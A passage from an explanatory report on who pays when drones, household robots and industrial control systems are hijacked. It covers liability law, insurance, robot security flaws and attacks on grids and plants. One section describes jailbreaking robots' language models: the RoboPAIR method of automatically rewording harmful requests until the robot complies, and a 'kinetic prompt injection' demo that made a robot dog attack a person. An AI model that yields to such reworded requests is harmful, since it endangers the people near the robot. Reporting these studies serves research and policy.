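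The target was a Hornet Mini made by Adaptive Flight, which was working with the laboratory on the project (Rees, 2012, *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*). The false signal made the drone's receiver register a straight upward climb, so the drone flew downwards. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys) describes this as one of several capture demonstrations. The University of Texas at Austin (2012) called it the first successful demonstration of its kind and noted that Congress wanted thousands of civilian drones in American airspace by 2015.

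The test is good evidence that spoofing can bring down a drone that relies on civilian GPS, but weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed, because the researchers owned the drone and knew how it navigated. Many newer drones also use cameras and other sensors that may reveal a false position. Iran had earlier claimed to have captured a CIA drone by similar means, but neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained how that drone was lost.

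The clearest civilian incidents involve jamming. In October 2018, 46 drones fell into Victoria Harbour during a light show in Hong Kong, and the organisers blamed GPS jamming. The incident caused at least HK$1 million in damage, but nobody was hurt. In May 2012, a Schiebel S-100 uncrewed helicopter crashed into its control vehicle near Incheon in South Korea, killing an engineer. GPS jamming from North Korea was affecting the area at the time, though the crew's response to the lost signal may also have contributed. Flying over water was probably the Hong Kong operator's most useful precaution. It would have worked equally well against a software fault or a hijacker, and it required no knowledge of radio security.

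### Who pays for damage on the ground

In Britain, the surveying company would have to pay after any of these attacks. *Civil Aviation Act 1982, Section 76* makes an aircraft's owner strictly liable for injury or damage the aircraft causes to people or property below while in flight, taking off or landing. The section has no exception for unauthorised use and no cap on liability, but strict liability does not apply if the victim's own negligence contributed to the damage. If the owner hires out the aircraft without a crew for more than 14 days, the hirer is liable instead.

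The owner can claim an indemnity from anyone else who is legally liable, including the hijacker and perhaps a manufacturer that sold a defective control link. Under British law, a pedestrian hit by a hijacked drone is in a much better position than one hit by a hijacked ordinary car, who would have to prove that the owner was negligent.

In *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), a review of English aviation law for the government, the Law Commission expects strict liability to continue for air carriers that use remotely piloted or autonomous aircraft. It adds that product liability may need more work where such aircraft rely on AI. An advantage of strict liability is that a court need not decide who was flying. Under British drone rules, a flight is autonomous if no remote pilot can intervene, so a drone seems to become autonomous mid-flight if jamming cuts it off from its pilot.

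Germany also makes an aircraft's keeper strictly liable. But under section 33 of its Aviation Act, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz as the *Luftverkehrsgesetz*, the keeper is not liable for unauthorised use unless their own fault made it possible, as under the rule for cars. Austria has nearly the same rule, but the keeper is also liable if the use was made possible by the fault of staff they allowed to help operate the aircraft, according to JUSLINE's *§ 149 LFG*. An employee's weak password could therefore make an Austrian company liable.

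If the attacker took over the control link and flew the surveying drone across town, the German exception would probably apply. The company would then owe nothing under section 33 unless it had, for instance, ignored an update that would have stopped the attack. But the exception requires somebody to "use" the aircraft, and as with cars, a user probably has to act in their own interest and have a position similar to a keeper's. A thief who spoofs a drone into landing in his garden might qualify. Someone who makes it dive into a street is harder to describe as its user, and someone who jams every receiver in the neighbourhood has not used the drone.

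In those cases the company would probably have to pay even if it had done nothing wrong. Unlike the rule for cars, Section 33 has no force majeure defence, and a decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Omnilex, 2016) confirms that the liability is that strict. The operator's liability is therefore clearer when the attacker has less control. This is odd but can be defended, because losing the signal is a foreseeable risk of satellite navigation, while a thief takes the operator's place.

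The German rule limits what the keeper owes without fault. For aircraft under 500 kilograms, the total limit is 750,000 special drawing rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, or roughly €900,000. Each victim can receive at most €600,000 as a lump sum. Two victims with claims of at least €600,000 each would get about €450,000 each because of the total limit. A negligent keeper may owe more under ordinary tort law.

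The *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* (1952), known as the Rome Convention, also deals with unauthorised use, but it places the burden of proof on the person entitled to control the aircraft, who is jointly and severally liable with the unlawful user unless they prove that they took due care to prevent the use. This seems a sensible compromise for hijacks, because the operator, unlike the pedestrian, knows which passwords and updates it used. However, the convention covers only foreign aircraft, so it would not apply to the surveying company's flights at home.

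Spoofing raises the same problem under the Rome Convention as in Germany, since the exception again depends on somebody making use of the aircraft. Operators are also not liable for damage caused directly by armed conflict, which might cover a drone that strays because of military jamming. The unlawful user's liability is unlimited, while the operator's is capped according to the aircraft's weight and at 500,000 gold francs per person killed or injured. That is the value of about 29.5 kilograms of gold, which is worth far more now than in 1952.

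In the United States, the pedestrian would usually have to prove negligence. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, recommends strict liability for ground damage from aircraft. Most courts have not adopted that rule, though a few states, including New Jersey and Delaware, have done so by statute. Under negligence law, a company might be liable if it had left a known flaw in its drones' control link unfixed, but probably not if it had flown carefully and suffered an unexpected jamming attack.

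| Law | Attacker flies the drone | Attacker only spoofs or jams | Cap on strict liability for a small drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Owner pays | Owner pays | None |
| Germany | Keeper pays only if at fault | Keeper probably pays | 750,000 SDR in total and €600,000 per person |
| Rome Convention | Operator pays unless it proves due care | Operator probably pays, except in armed conflict | By weight, and 500,000 gold francs per person |
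| Most US states | Owner pays only if negligent | Owner pays only if negligent | Not applicable |

### A treaty written for hijacked aircraft

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, added modernising the Rome Convention to its legal agenda in 2000 (*Introductory Note*, ICAO, 2008). The attacks of September 2001 showed how much damage a hijacked aircraft could do on the ground. Negotiators eventually separated ordinary accidents from deliberate attacks, and in May 2009 a conference in Montreal adopted the *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* (2009; text reproduced by the Centre for International Law).

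This convention covers nearly everything a law on hijack liability would need. The operator must compensate people on the ground for damage from an "act of unlawful interference", whether or not it was at fault. It remains the operator even after somebody else seizes the aircraft, and there is no exception for unauthorised use. In return, the convention caps the operator's liability at an amount that rises with the aircraft's mass, from 750,000 SDR at 500 kilograms or less to 700 million SDR (about $1 billion) above 500 tonnes. Operators must carry insurance for these amounts.

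An international fund would pay for damage above the cap, up to 3 billion SDR (roughly $4 billion) per event. The money would come from a charge on each passenger and tonne of cargo. If insurers stopped covering hijacking or charged more than operators could afford, the fund could also pay the operator's share.

A victim whose losses exceed even the fund's limit can claim more from the operator only by proving that the operator or its employees contributed to the attack intentionally or recklessly, not just negligently. The convention presumes that an operator was not reckless if it had put the required security system into practice.

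The operator can try to recover its payments from the hijackers and from others, but it can claim from someone who did not commit, organise or finance the attack only to the extent that this person could have bought insurance at a commercially reasonable price. The convention exempts owners and lenders who merely hold title to an aircraft, so it answers one of the questions Buterin left open by making the operator pay rather than the owner.

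The arrangement would protect victims well but give operators limited reason to improve security. If an event involves several aircraft from the same operator, only the cap for the heaviest one applies. If a hijacker broke into a delivery company's systems and crashed 500 drones at once, the company would owe at most 750,000 SDR in total, or 1,500 SDR per drone, and the fund would cover the rest. Airlines with better security would not get a lower passenger charge, because the convention forbids setting contributions that discriminate between operators. Regulators and insurers would have to provide most of the pressure to take precautions.

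Drones would also fit the convention awkwardly. It defines unlawful interference by reference to two older treaties, one on seizing aircraft and one on sabotage. The seizure treaty originally covered only hijackers on board, although a 2010 protocol added seizure by technological means. Spoofing might count under the sabotage treaty, which prohibits communicating false information that endangers an aircraft in flight. But the convention covers only international flights unless a country opts to include domestic ones. It also treats an aircraft as "in flight" from the moment its external doors are closed after loading, which is hard to apply to a surveying drone because it has no doors.

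In any case, the convention is not in force. It needs 35 countries to join, together accounting for at least 750 million departing passengers a year. ICAO's status list shows ten ratifications and accessions, the latest being Ghana's in 2018. The nine countries with passenger figures on the list declared about 13 million in total, less than 2% of what is needed. No EU member state has signed, nor has the United States or China. This may be because countries with many passengers would supply most of the fund's money, and their airlines might prefer to rely on national schemes.

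### Compulsory insurance and the hijacking exclusion

European law already requires much of the insurance that the convention envisaged. EU Regulation 785/2004 sets minimum liability cover by take-off mass, starting at 750,000 SDR for aircraft under 500 kilograms. The cover must include hijacking, sabotage, unlawful seizure and terrorism, though non-commercial operators of aircraft under 500 kilograms need not insure against war and terrorism.

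The regulation exempts "model aircraft" under 20 kilograms, which made sense for hobbyists but less sense once companies began flying 5-kilogram drones commercially. *Drone insurance*, from the EU aviation safety agency (EASA), says that insurance is compulsory above 20 kilograms and that most member states also require it for lighter drones. According to Luftfartstilsynet's *Liability insurance*, Norway requires at least 750,000 SDR of cover for all drones except certified toys, and exempts some flights by drones under 250 grams.

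Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. In an assessment of possible changes, the Department for Transport (2022) identified the term "model aircraft" as a problem. Coverdrone, which sells drone insurance, tells customers that commercial operators need the cover even if the exemption seems to apply to them. It has a financial interest in that reading, but the reading is a natural one, since a drone that a company uses to survey a roof would not normally be called a model aircraft.

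An insured operator may still have no cover for a hijack. Aviation liability policies commonly contain AVN 48B, a standard exclusion from the London insurance market for war, hijacking and related risks. Its hijacking paragraph applies only to hijackings by people on board the aircraft, so it does not exclude remote takeovers. But another paragraph excludes any malicious act or act of sabotage, which would include most takeovers and probably deliberate spoofing and jamming. The policy also does not cover claims that arise while the aircraft is outside the insured's control because of one of these events.

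Operators can buy most of this cover back for an extra premium, usually through an endorsement called AVN 52. Selling cover against hijacking gives insurers a reason to ask about security. But they can cancel the buy-back cover at seven days' notice, and they did so after the attacks of September 2001. They then offered third-party cover of only $50 million, and governments had to step in to keep airlines flying. A drafter who wants owners to insure against AI hijacks should expect insurers to react similarly after the first expensive one. The risk of such cancellations is presumably why the 2009 convention let its fund replace missing insurance.

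A British drone owner is strictly liable after a hijack, but if the surveying company bought the cheapest policy, without the hijacking endorsement, the pedestrian may recover only what the small firm itself can pay. A regulator could prevent this by checking that the policy covers hijacking before it authorises the company's flights.

### New security rules for drones

Recent regulation has made owners easier to identify, which makes strict liability easier to enforce, but it has done less to make drones hard to hijack. Britain already required most owners of camera drones to register as operators. On 1 January 2026 it began requiring people to pass a theory test before flying drones of 100 grams or more, down from 250 grams, and started to phase in Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast its identity and location. A victim can use a registration number on the wreckage to find the owner,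 even if someone else was flying the drone.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules in August 2025 for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The rules would require operators to protect their networks and equipment against unauthorised access. That December, the Federal Communications Commission blocked approval of new foreign-made drone models, though people may continue to fly the drones they already own. Like the American restrictions on Chinese car technology, the block does not address badly designed control links in domestic products.

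From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose the same security duties on manufacturers of drones that do not need aviation certification, including most hobby drones, as on router makers. Certification of larger drones has been slow to develop. The Law Commission found that Britain had no technical standards for certifying them, although new international standards were due to apply from 26 November 2026.

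The Law Commission also wants to update the offence of hijacking in the Aviation Security Act 1982, which currently requires the hijacker to be on board, according to New Law Journal's *Law Commission launches recommendations on drones*. The amendment would cover people who seize an aircraft remotely by technological means. It would make prosecution easier but would not change who pays under section 76. The commission published its final report on 20 May 2026, according to its *Aviation autonomy* project page, and the government's interim response was due within six months.

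### Commercial fleets and hobby pilots

Strict liability suits commercial drone operators fairly well. They are registered, they can buy hijacking cover, and in Britain and the EU they need permission for riskier flights, so a regulator or insurer can inspect their procedures. They may not be able to redesign a GPS receiver, but they can choose not to fly over a crowd, whereas a commuter has no similar choice about driving near pedestrians. Much of the case for strict liability rests on the operators' choice, because a court applying negligence law would struggle to decide how many flights over a town centre were too many.

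The case for strict liability is weaker for hobby pilots. Someone with a €400 drone cannot add encryption to its control link, may not recognise spoofing, and may be unable to pay damages. Strict liability still gives hobby pilots a reason to fly over empty fields, but rules on flying near people do that more directly and apply before anyone is hurt. Germany reduces the risk of unpaid damages by requiring every keeper except the federal and state governments to carry insurance. Britain has a stricter liability rule but does not require recreational pilots of drones under 20 kilograms to insure. Victims there have a stronger claim than in Germany, but may find that nobody can pay it.

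## Home and humanoid robots and the EU Machinery Regulation

Drones can be kept away from people, but household robots are bought to work near them. Someone who hijacks a household robot can use it to spy on a family, as they could with a camera, and can also make it walk into a child, grip someone's arm, turn on a gas hob or open the front door to a burglar. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a test, shared at the IROS 2026 robotics conference, in which a hacked robot stabbed a mock human hand. Most of the evidence about hijacked robots comes from demonstrations like this one, because criminals have so far shown little interest in robots.

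### Weight, speed and falls

The humanoids now on sale to the public are lighter than most adults. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree lists its G1 at about 35 kilograms, with a top speed of 2 metres per second. 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025. The company says NEO weighs about 30 kilograms and can lift 70. Unitree's robot dog, the Go2, weighs about 15 kilograms, but some versions can run at 3.5 metres per second.

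A moving object's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so the G1 carries 70 joules at full speed and the Go2 about 92. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) gives the example of a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres per second, which carries 225 joules. That is about as much as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres, and enough to injure someone severely.

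A robot may do more harm by falling on someone than by colliding with them. If the G1's centre of mass is 70 centimetres above the floor, the robot releases about 240 joules when it topples, more than three times its kinetic energy at full speed, though only part of that would reach a person underneath. A hijacker needs little skill to make a legged robot fall, because it has to keep correcting its balance. According to Sabouri, a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step on the stairs.

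Sabouri's survey also shows how little direct research exists on four-legged robots. It classes only 15 of its 130 sources as direct, peer-reviewed evidence about them. Most of the others concern cars, drones and other machines, so their results may not apply.

### What the Unitree G1 sent home

The best-known study of a humanoid's security comes from Alias Robotics, which sells robot security. Its researchers took a Unitree G1 apart, examined its software and recorded the data it sent while running. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) summarises the results alongside Makris and Finisterre's separate work on Unitree's Bluetooth connection.

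The robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its user. The report covered the battery, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and which software services were running. The researchers recorded this during a ten-minute session in September 2025, long enough for only two or three reports.

They also found that the robot continuously captured sound and had software for streaming video to the cloud, but they could not confirm that it transmitted any sound or video. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, the longer report on the same robot, less cautiously lists audio and visual data among the information transmitted. The shorter paper's version seems safer to rely on. However, that paper also gives a measured rate of about 1 megabit per second to the main server, thousands of times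 more than the reports sent every five minutes would need, and doesn't explain the difference. A longer recording might have shown what the rest of the traffic was.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concluded that the G1 could be used both for spying and as a base for attacking other computers. To test the second use, they ran Alias Robotics' own AI hacking software on the robot. It mapped Unitree's servers and prepared attacks, which the researchers chose not to carry out. They recommended AI-powered defences of the kind Alias Robotics makes, so the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion. However, they also called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

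Unitree responded on LinkedIn in late September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes for the security problems users had found and would distribute them soon.

### Bluetooth takeovers

For hijack liability, the Bluetooth flaw matters more than the data reports. Owners use Bluetooth to connect a new Unitree robot to their Wi-Fi. Unitree had built the same encryption key into every robot, and the setup software did not properly check what it received, so anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say the flaw affected the G1, H1 and R1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs. Sabouri adds that an attack could spread from one robot to the next. Each of Boston Dynamics' Spot robot dogs has its own key, which shows that Unitree's shared key was a design choice, and a household could not have changed it.

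In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two more flaws that gave attackers full control of the research and education version of the G1. One of the attacks began over Bluetooth. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) explains that a Unitree cloud service also gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Unitree fixed the cloud service in July, before security researcher Olivier Laflamme published his findings, and released new robot software on 1 September. Laflamme praised the company's quick response but had not checked whether the new software worked.

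An owner who ignored the September update might be negligent, but one whose robot was hijacked in June could have done almost nothing about the cloud service. Owners of Shark's robot vacuums could have done almost nothing either. A researcher found that someone could use credentials taken from one vacuum to command others, much as with the DJI Romo, and the manufacturer fixed the problem on its own servers.

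In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, published an analysis of 255 known robot flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker could exploit 65.5% of them over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 49.8%, compared with 90% for flaws in AI software, though some of the other robot flaws may have undocumented fixes. By the group's own estimate, 31.8% of the robot flaws could have serious physical effects. These figures describe known flaws, not the share of robots that a hijacker could take over.

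### Robots that a stranger can talk into causing harm

Some robots use a language model to turn a spoken or written request, such as "bring me the cup", into motor commands. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can sometimes get around a refusal by rewording the request, which requires no password or radio equipment.

In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania automated this with a method called RoboPAIR. Sabouri counts their work among the few studies that apply directly to four-legged robots. One language model repeatedly rewrote a harmful request until the robot's model accepted it, and a further check ensured that the robot could carry out the answer. The researchers reported a 100% success rate on a Go2, a wheeled robot and a language model for self-driving cars. The Go2 relied on GPT-3.5, which is very old by 2026 standards, so this figure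 is a poor estimate for robots with newer models.

But the problem remains. The Russian news report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) describes a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, where a group called BT6 used only words to make a Unitree Go2 robot dog attack a person. The report calls this technique "kinetic prompt injection".

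A law on hijack liability would have to say whether talking to a robot can count as hijacking it. A burglar who persuades a robot to unlock the door has taken control without the owner's consent, just as a hacker would. A dinner guest who has permission to give the robot orders, and persuades it to throw a knife, is harder to classify. Ordinary negligence law seems adequate in the guest's case, since the victim knows whom to sue. The owner's main precaution against the burglar would be to limit who can give the robot orders, which is possible only if the manufacturer built in a way to recognise people.

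### Hijacking as a machine safety problem

European law has long required manufacturers to put guards on saws and stop buttons on conveyor belts. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, also requires them to protect machines against hijacking. It replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027.

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation, on "protection against corruption", requires manufacturers to design a machine so that connecting another device to it, directly or remotely, does not create a hazard. They must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them against accidental or deliberate tampering. The machine must also be able to show which safety software is installed and must collect evidence of changes to its software, whether legitimate or not.

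Section 1.2.1, on the safety and reliability of control systems, requires them to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. A regulator might consider an attack through a key shared by every robot, as in the Unitree case, easy to foresee, especially after researchers have published one, but might not take the same view of an attack through a previously unknown flaw in a well-tested component. Under the same section, a loss of wireless connection must not create a hazard, and a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space.

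The control system must keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload. For self-evolving machines, it must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. These records could show whether a hijack, a fault or an owner's mistake caused a robot to hurt someone. But the regulation requires them only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks. It gives an injured person no right to see them, so a victim would have to persuade a court to order disclosure.

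The regulation's stopping rules suit a conveyor belt better than a humanoid. Manufacturers must ensure that a machine cuts power to its motors after a normal stop, but a standing humanoid that loses power may fall on the person who stopped it. The regulation also allows an operational stop, which keeps the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. But a balancing robot needs software to maintain that state, and a hijacker may control the software. Physical limits are more dependable because a hijacker cannot make a weak motor stronger or a padded arm harder, but they also make the robot less useful for carrying heavy loads.

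### Who certifies the robot

EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists several certification procedures under the EU Machinery Regulation. The simplest is internal production control, in which the manufacturer checks its own design and declares that it complies. In EU type-examination, an independent body examines the design first.

Manufacturers can certify most machines themselves, and humanoids are not on the list of categories that need independent certification. The list does include systems that use self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping. It is debatable whether a model that no longer learns after sale counts as self-evolving. If it doesn't, a manufacturer can certify its own humanoid. The European Commission can add a category that presents a serious inherent risk if, for example, the methods for assessing a new technology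 are still uncertain. That description seems to fit humanoids well.

The regulation may not cover a robot sold for the home. Article 2 excludes household appliances "intended for domestic use" if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. The exclusion makes sense for a vacuum cleaner. It is unclear whether it also applies to a 30-kilogram machine that folds laundry and opens doors, although folding laundry is a household task. If it does, the same robot could need protection against corruption when its manufacturer intends it for a care home but not when intended for a family.

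The family's robot would still have to meet the EU's radio equipment rules, which have included security requirements since August 2025, and the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027. But those security requirements cover networks, data and software flaws much more than what a robot's arms may do after someone hacks it. The Commission could fix this by stating that a mobile robot with arms is not a household appliance.

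### Late changes and missing standards

In July 2026, the EU changed how it regulates AI in machines. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, high-risk AI requirements will no longer apply to machinery directly through the AI Act. The Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP says the change is meant to reorganise manufacturers' duties, not remove them, but that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

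Trade unionists are more worried. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a warehouse forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so the emergency brake never engages and no record shows why. Ståhl and Romani object that workers could wait two years for AI-specific protections. The separate rules on tampering don't depend on the Commission's next step, so the delay matters more for AI that makes mistakes than for hijacked robots.

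Industry groups also wanted more time. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) argued that manufacturers might interpret the new requirements differently because they must align them with other new EU laws. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, industry representatives wanted to delay the rules on corruption and logging until 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin. The July amendment left the regulation's general start date at 20 January 2027. Baker McKenzie points out that machines placed on the EU market before then need only comply with the 2006 directive. The new rules therefore don't cover the thousands of humanoids already sold.

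Manufacturers usually show that they comply with such broad requirements by following a detailed technical standard. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that the relevant standard, EN 50742, was still a final draft awaiting a vote in October 2026. Under the draft, a manufacturer identifies the components whose corruption would endanger people, considers who might attack them and how, and then chooses a security level from 0 to 3 for each safety function. Protections include checking that commands come from an authorised source and that the machine starts only software signed by the manufacturer. If the machine detects tampering with safety data, it must go into a safe state. The draft's worked examples include a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane. Both have a more obvious safe state than a humanoid robot, which could fall if it stopped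 partway down a flight of stairs.

Standards for humanoids are less advanced. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively balance. It first published ISO 13482, its standard for personal care robots, in 2014, well before companies sold humanoids to households.

The United States has focused on where robots come from. Antipov also reported in July 2026 that the country had banned sales of Chinese humanoid robots over fears of hijacking, data theft and tampered updates.

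### Households make poor defendants

In Britain, Germany and the United States, a visitor injured by a hijacked household robot would normally have to prove that the owner was negligent. French law makes the custodian of almost any object strictly liable for the harm it causes, but a hijacker might replace the owner as custodian, as a car thief does.

Holding the owner strictly liable for a hijacked robot would help the visitor only if the owner could pay. Households have to insure their cars but not their robots. Many home insurance policies include some liability cover, but in the United States it often starts at $100,000, which may not be enough for a serious injury. Like a car owner, the household also has no practical way to inspect the software.

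A bigger problem is that the likely victims live in the house. Owners cannot sue themselves, and home insurance commonly excludes injuries to family members who live with the policyholder. If a hijacked robot fell on the owner's child, holding the owner liable for the hijack might only move money from a parent to the child. The family would need a claim against the manufacturer.

Some household robots also rely on remote human operators. 1X offers to have an employee steer NEO remotely, with the owner's permission, through chores it has not yet learned. A hijacker who broke into that system would have full control of the robot's movements, and a family used to a stranger controlling the robot might not notice anything wrong. The sensible defendant is 1X because it runs the system, as a carmaker runs its backend.

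Buterin's phrase "owners or operators" would cover 1X as the operator. But a rule that applied only to owners would have odd results, because 1X sells NEO for about $20,000 or rents it for $499 a month. If 1X keeps title to the rented robots, it would be liable when one is hijacked, while customers who bought the same robot would be liable themselves.

### Warehouses and care homes

A warehouse company is much better placed to prevent a hijack. It can put robots on a separate network, fence off their work area, install stop buttons and pay someone to check that these measures work. Like a bus operator, it can also demand security terms before it buys. But hijack liability may give its workers little extra protection. In Germany and most American states, injured employees receive workers' compensation without proving fault and generally cannot sue their employer for more. Unless a legislature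 changed this, hijack liability would mainly help visitors, contractors and people outside the building.

Even a professional operator can depend on the manufacturer for a fix. Spain's cyber security agency has warned of flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces and security teams. One flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it without logging in, and another could stop the real operator from taking back control. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the agency reported no fix. An operator that knows about the flaws can keep the robot away from people until they are fixed, so it would be reasonable to hold the operator liable if it doesn't.

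Care homes are a harder case because few employ security engineers, and their residents may be unable to get out of a robot's way or explain afterwards what happened. But the home decides what the robot does, just as a drone company decides where to fly. A robot that carries laundry along a staff corridor can hurt far fewer people than one that lifts residents out of bed, even if both have the same Bluetooth flaw. Strict liability would give the home a reason to consider that difference before buying a robot, particularly if its insurer charged more to cover a robot that lifts people.

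## Intrusions into water plants, power grids and petrochemical sites

Many small water utilities, like most care homes, have no security engineers, although a fault in their pumps can affect a whole town. Water plants, power grids and chemical works depend on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical processes. Hackers, many of them working for governments, have broken into these computers for more than a decade. The best-documented attacks caused no known deaths. But a hijacked chemical plant could do harm on the scale Buterin had in mind, and its owner usually has far more money than a household.

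### How a plant is controlled

Suppose a pump fills a town's water tower. A sensor measures the water level and reports it to a PLC, the small industrial computer that runs the pump. Several times a second, the PLC compares the level with the limits in its program. It might start the pump below 3 metres, stop it above 5 and raise an alarm at 5.5. An operator follows this on a screen and can change the limits or control the pump directly. Engineers write the program on another computer and load it onto the PLC.

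Plants that could explode or release poison usually have a safety system with its own sensors, controllers and valves. Its only job is to shut the process down when a reading such as pressure becomes dangerous. Many also have mechanical protection that software cannot override, such as a spring-loaded relief valve.

The crudest attack is to lock operators out by changing a PLC's password or network address. The pump it controls may then stop, or keep running with nobody able to adjust it. An intruder who takes over the operator's screen can send ordinary commands, and the PLC will execute them because it can't distinguish them from the operator's.

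Rewriting the PLC's program is more dangerous, because the intruder can also make the screen show normal readings. Hackers linked to Iran have tampered with programs at several American sites, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued with six other agencies. At one site, the new program kept the normal functions but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic. A process can then become unsafe without triggering an alarm, as Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos explains in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026).

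To cause an explosion, an intruder generally has to push the process past its limits and stop the safety system from reacting, which takes detailed knowledge of the particular plant. Operators told McLaughlin (2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*) that poisoning a water supply remotely might also be difficult. One of them, Chris Hughes of Cavendish, Vermont, became more worried after security experts raised other possibilities, such as bursting a pipe by making the pressure fluctuate.

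### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, and about 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. The hackers had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through malicious email attachments and had stolen the logins that staff used to reach the control systems from outside. Some operators watched the hackers move the cursor on their screens. The hackers also damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. The remote logins needed only a password, and requiring a second check, such as a code from a phone, would have made the stolen passwords much less useful.

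Hackers attacked again on 17 December 2016, through a single transmission substation near Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of its electricity for roughly an hour. Malware sent commands directly to the breakers, so nobody had to control them by hand through a hijacked operator's screen. Dragos later concluded that the hackers had also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. If this had worked, engineers hurrying to restore power might have damaged equipment that takes months to replace. In 2020, the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

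The outages were short largely because Ukrainian crews could still run the grid by hand. A more automated grid might be harder to restore if the company no longer has enough people who know how.

### The attack on a Saudi safety system

In 2017, the safety system at a petrochemical complex in Rabigh, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, twice shut down part of the plant for no obvious reason. After the second shutdown, in August, investigators found malware, which they named Triton, that could rewrite the safety controllers' programs.

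The intruders had apparently made a mistake. Each controller contained several processors that checked one another's programs, and when the programs didn't match, the controller shut the process down. If Triton had worked properly, the intruders could have left the plant running without protection, then pushed the process past its limits and caused an explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide. They may not have meant to go that far, but it is hard to think of a harmless reason for disabling a safety system. The United States later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over the intrusion.

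Both the owner and the manufacturer could have done more. The controllers had a physical key, and turning it to "run" stopped anyone from loading a new program over the network, but staff had left it in the "program" position. Triton also used a flaw in the controllers that their manufacturer, Schneider Electric, had not known about, so the owner could not have installed a fix, though turning the key would probably have been enough to stop the attack.

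This plant comes closer to what Buterin described than any other machine hackers have attacked so far. Two very large companies, Saudi Aramco and Sumitomo Chemical, held most of its shares, and an explosion or toxic release could have injured people outside the plant.

### Factory passwords in Aliquippa and Poland

The next cases did less damage and needed less skill. On 25 November 2023, hackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water line in Aliquippa, a town near Pittsburgh (Sophos, *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*). The hackers belonged to CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and left an anti-Israel message on the equipment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the attack caused no major disruption.

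The hackers were looking for PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics rather than targeting a particular town, and the FBI says they compromised at least 75 devices in the United States. The US cyber security agency CISA reports in *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) that the devices were open to the internet and still had default passwords. Aliquippa could have protected itself in a few minutes by changing the password, but Unitronics could have done the same for all its customers by requiring them to choose a new one.

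In Poland, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025, in freezing weather. They damaged the devices that let electricity companies monitor and control the farms remotely, and some of the devices were beyond repair. The farms kept generating electricity. On the same day, hackers tried to wipe the computers of a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, but security software blocked them. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, concluded that the grid would have stayed stable even if all the affected farms had stopped. It linked the attack to a different Russian group from the one that private security companies suspected.

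The hackers had logged in through firewalls that allowed remote access with only a password, and some of the farms' equipment still had factory passwords. The farms' owners could keep selling electricity, so they lost little beyond the damaged devices, while the companies that balance the grid lost the ability to control the farms. This supports owner liability, because an owner in that position has too little reason to pay for security unless it also has to pay for other people's losses.

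### The July 2026 attacks on American water systems

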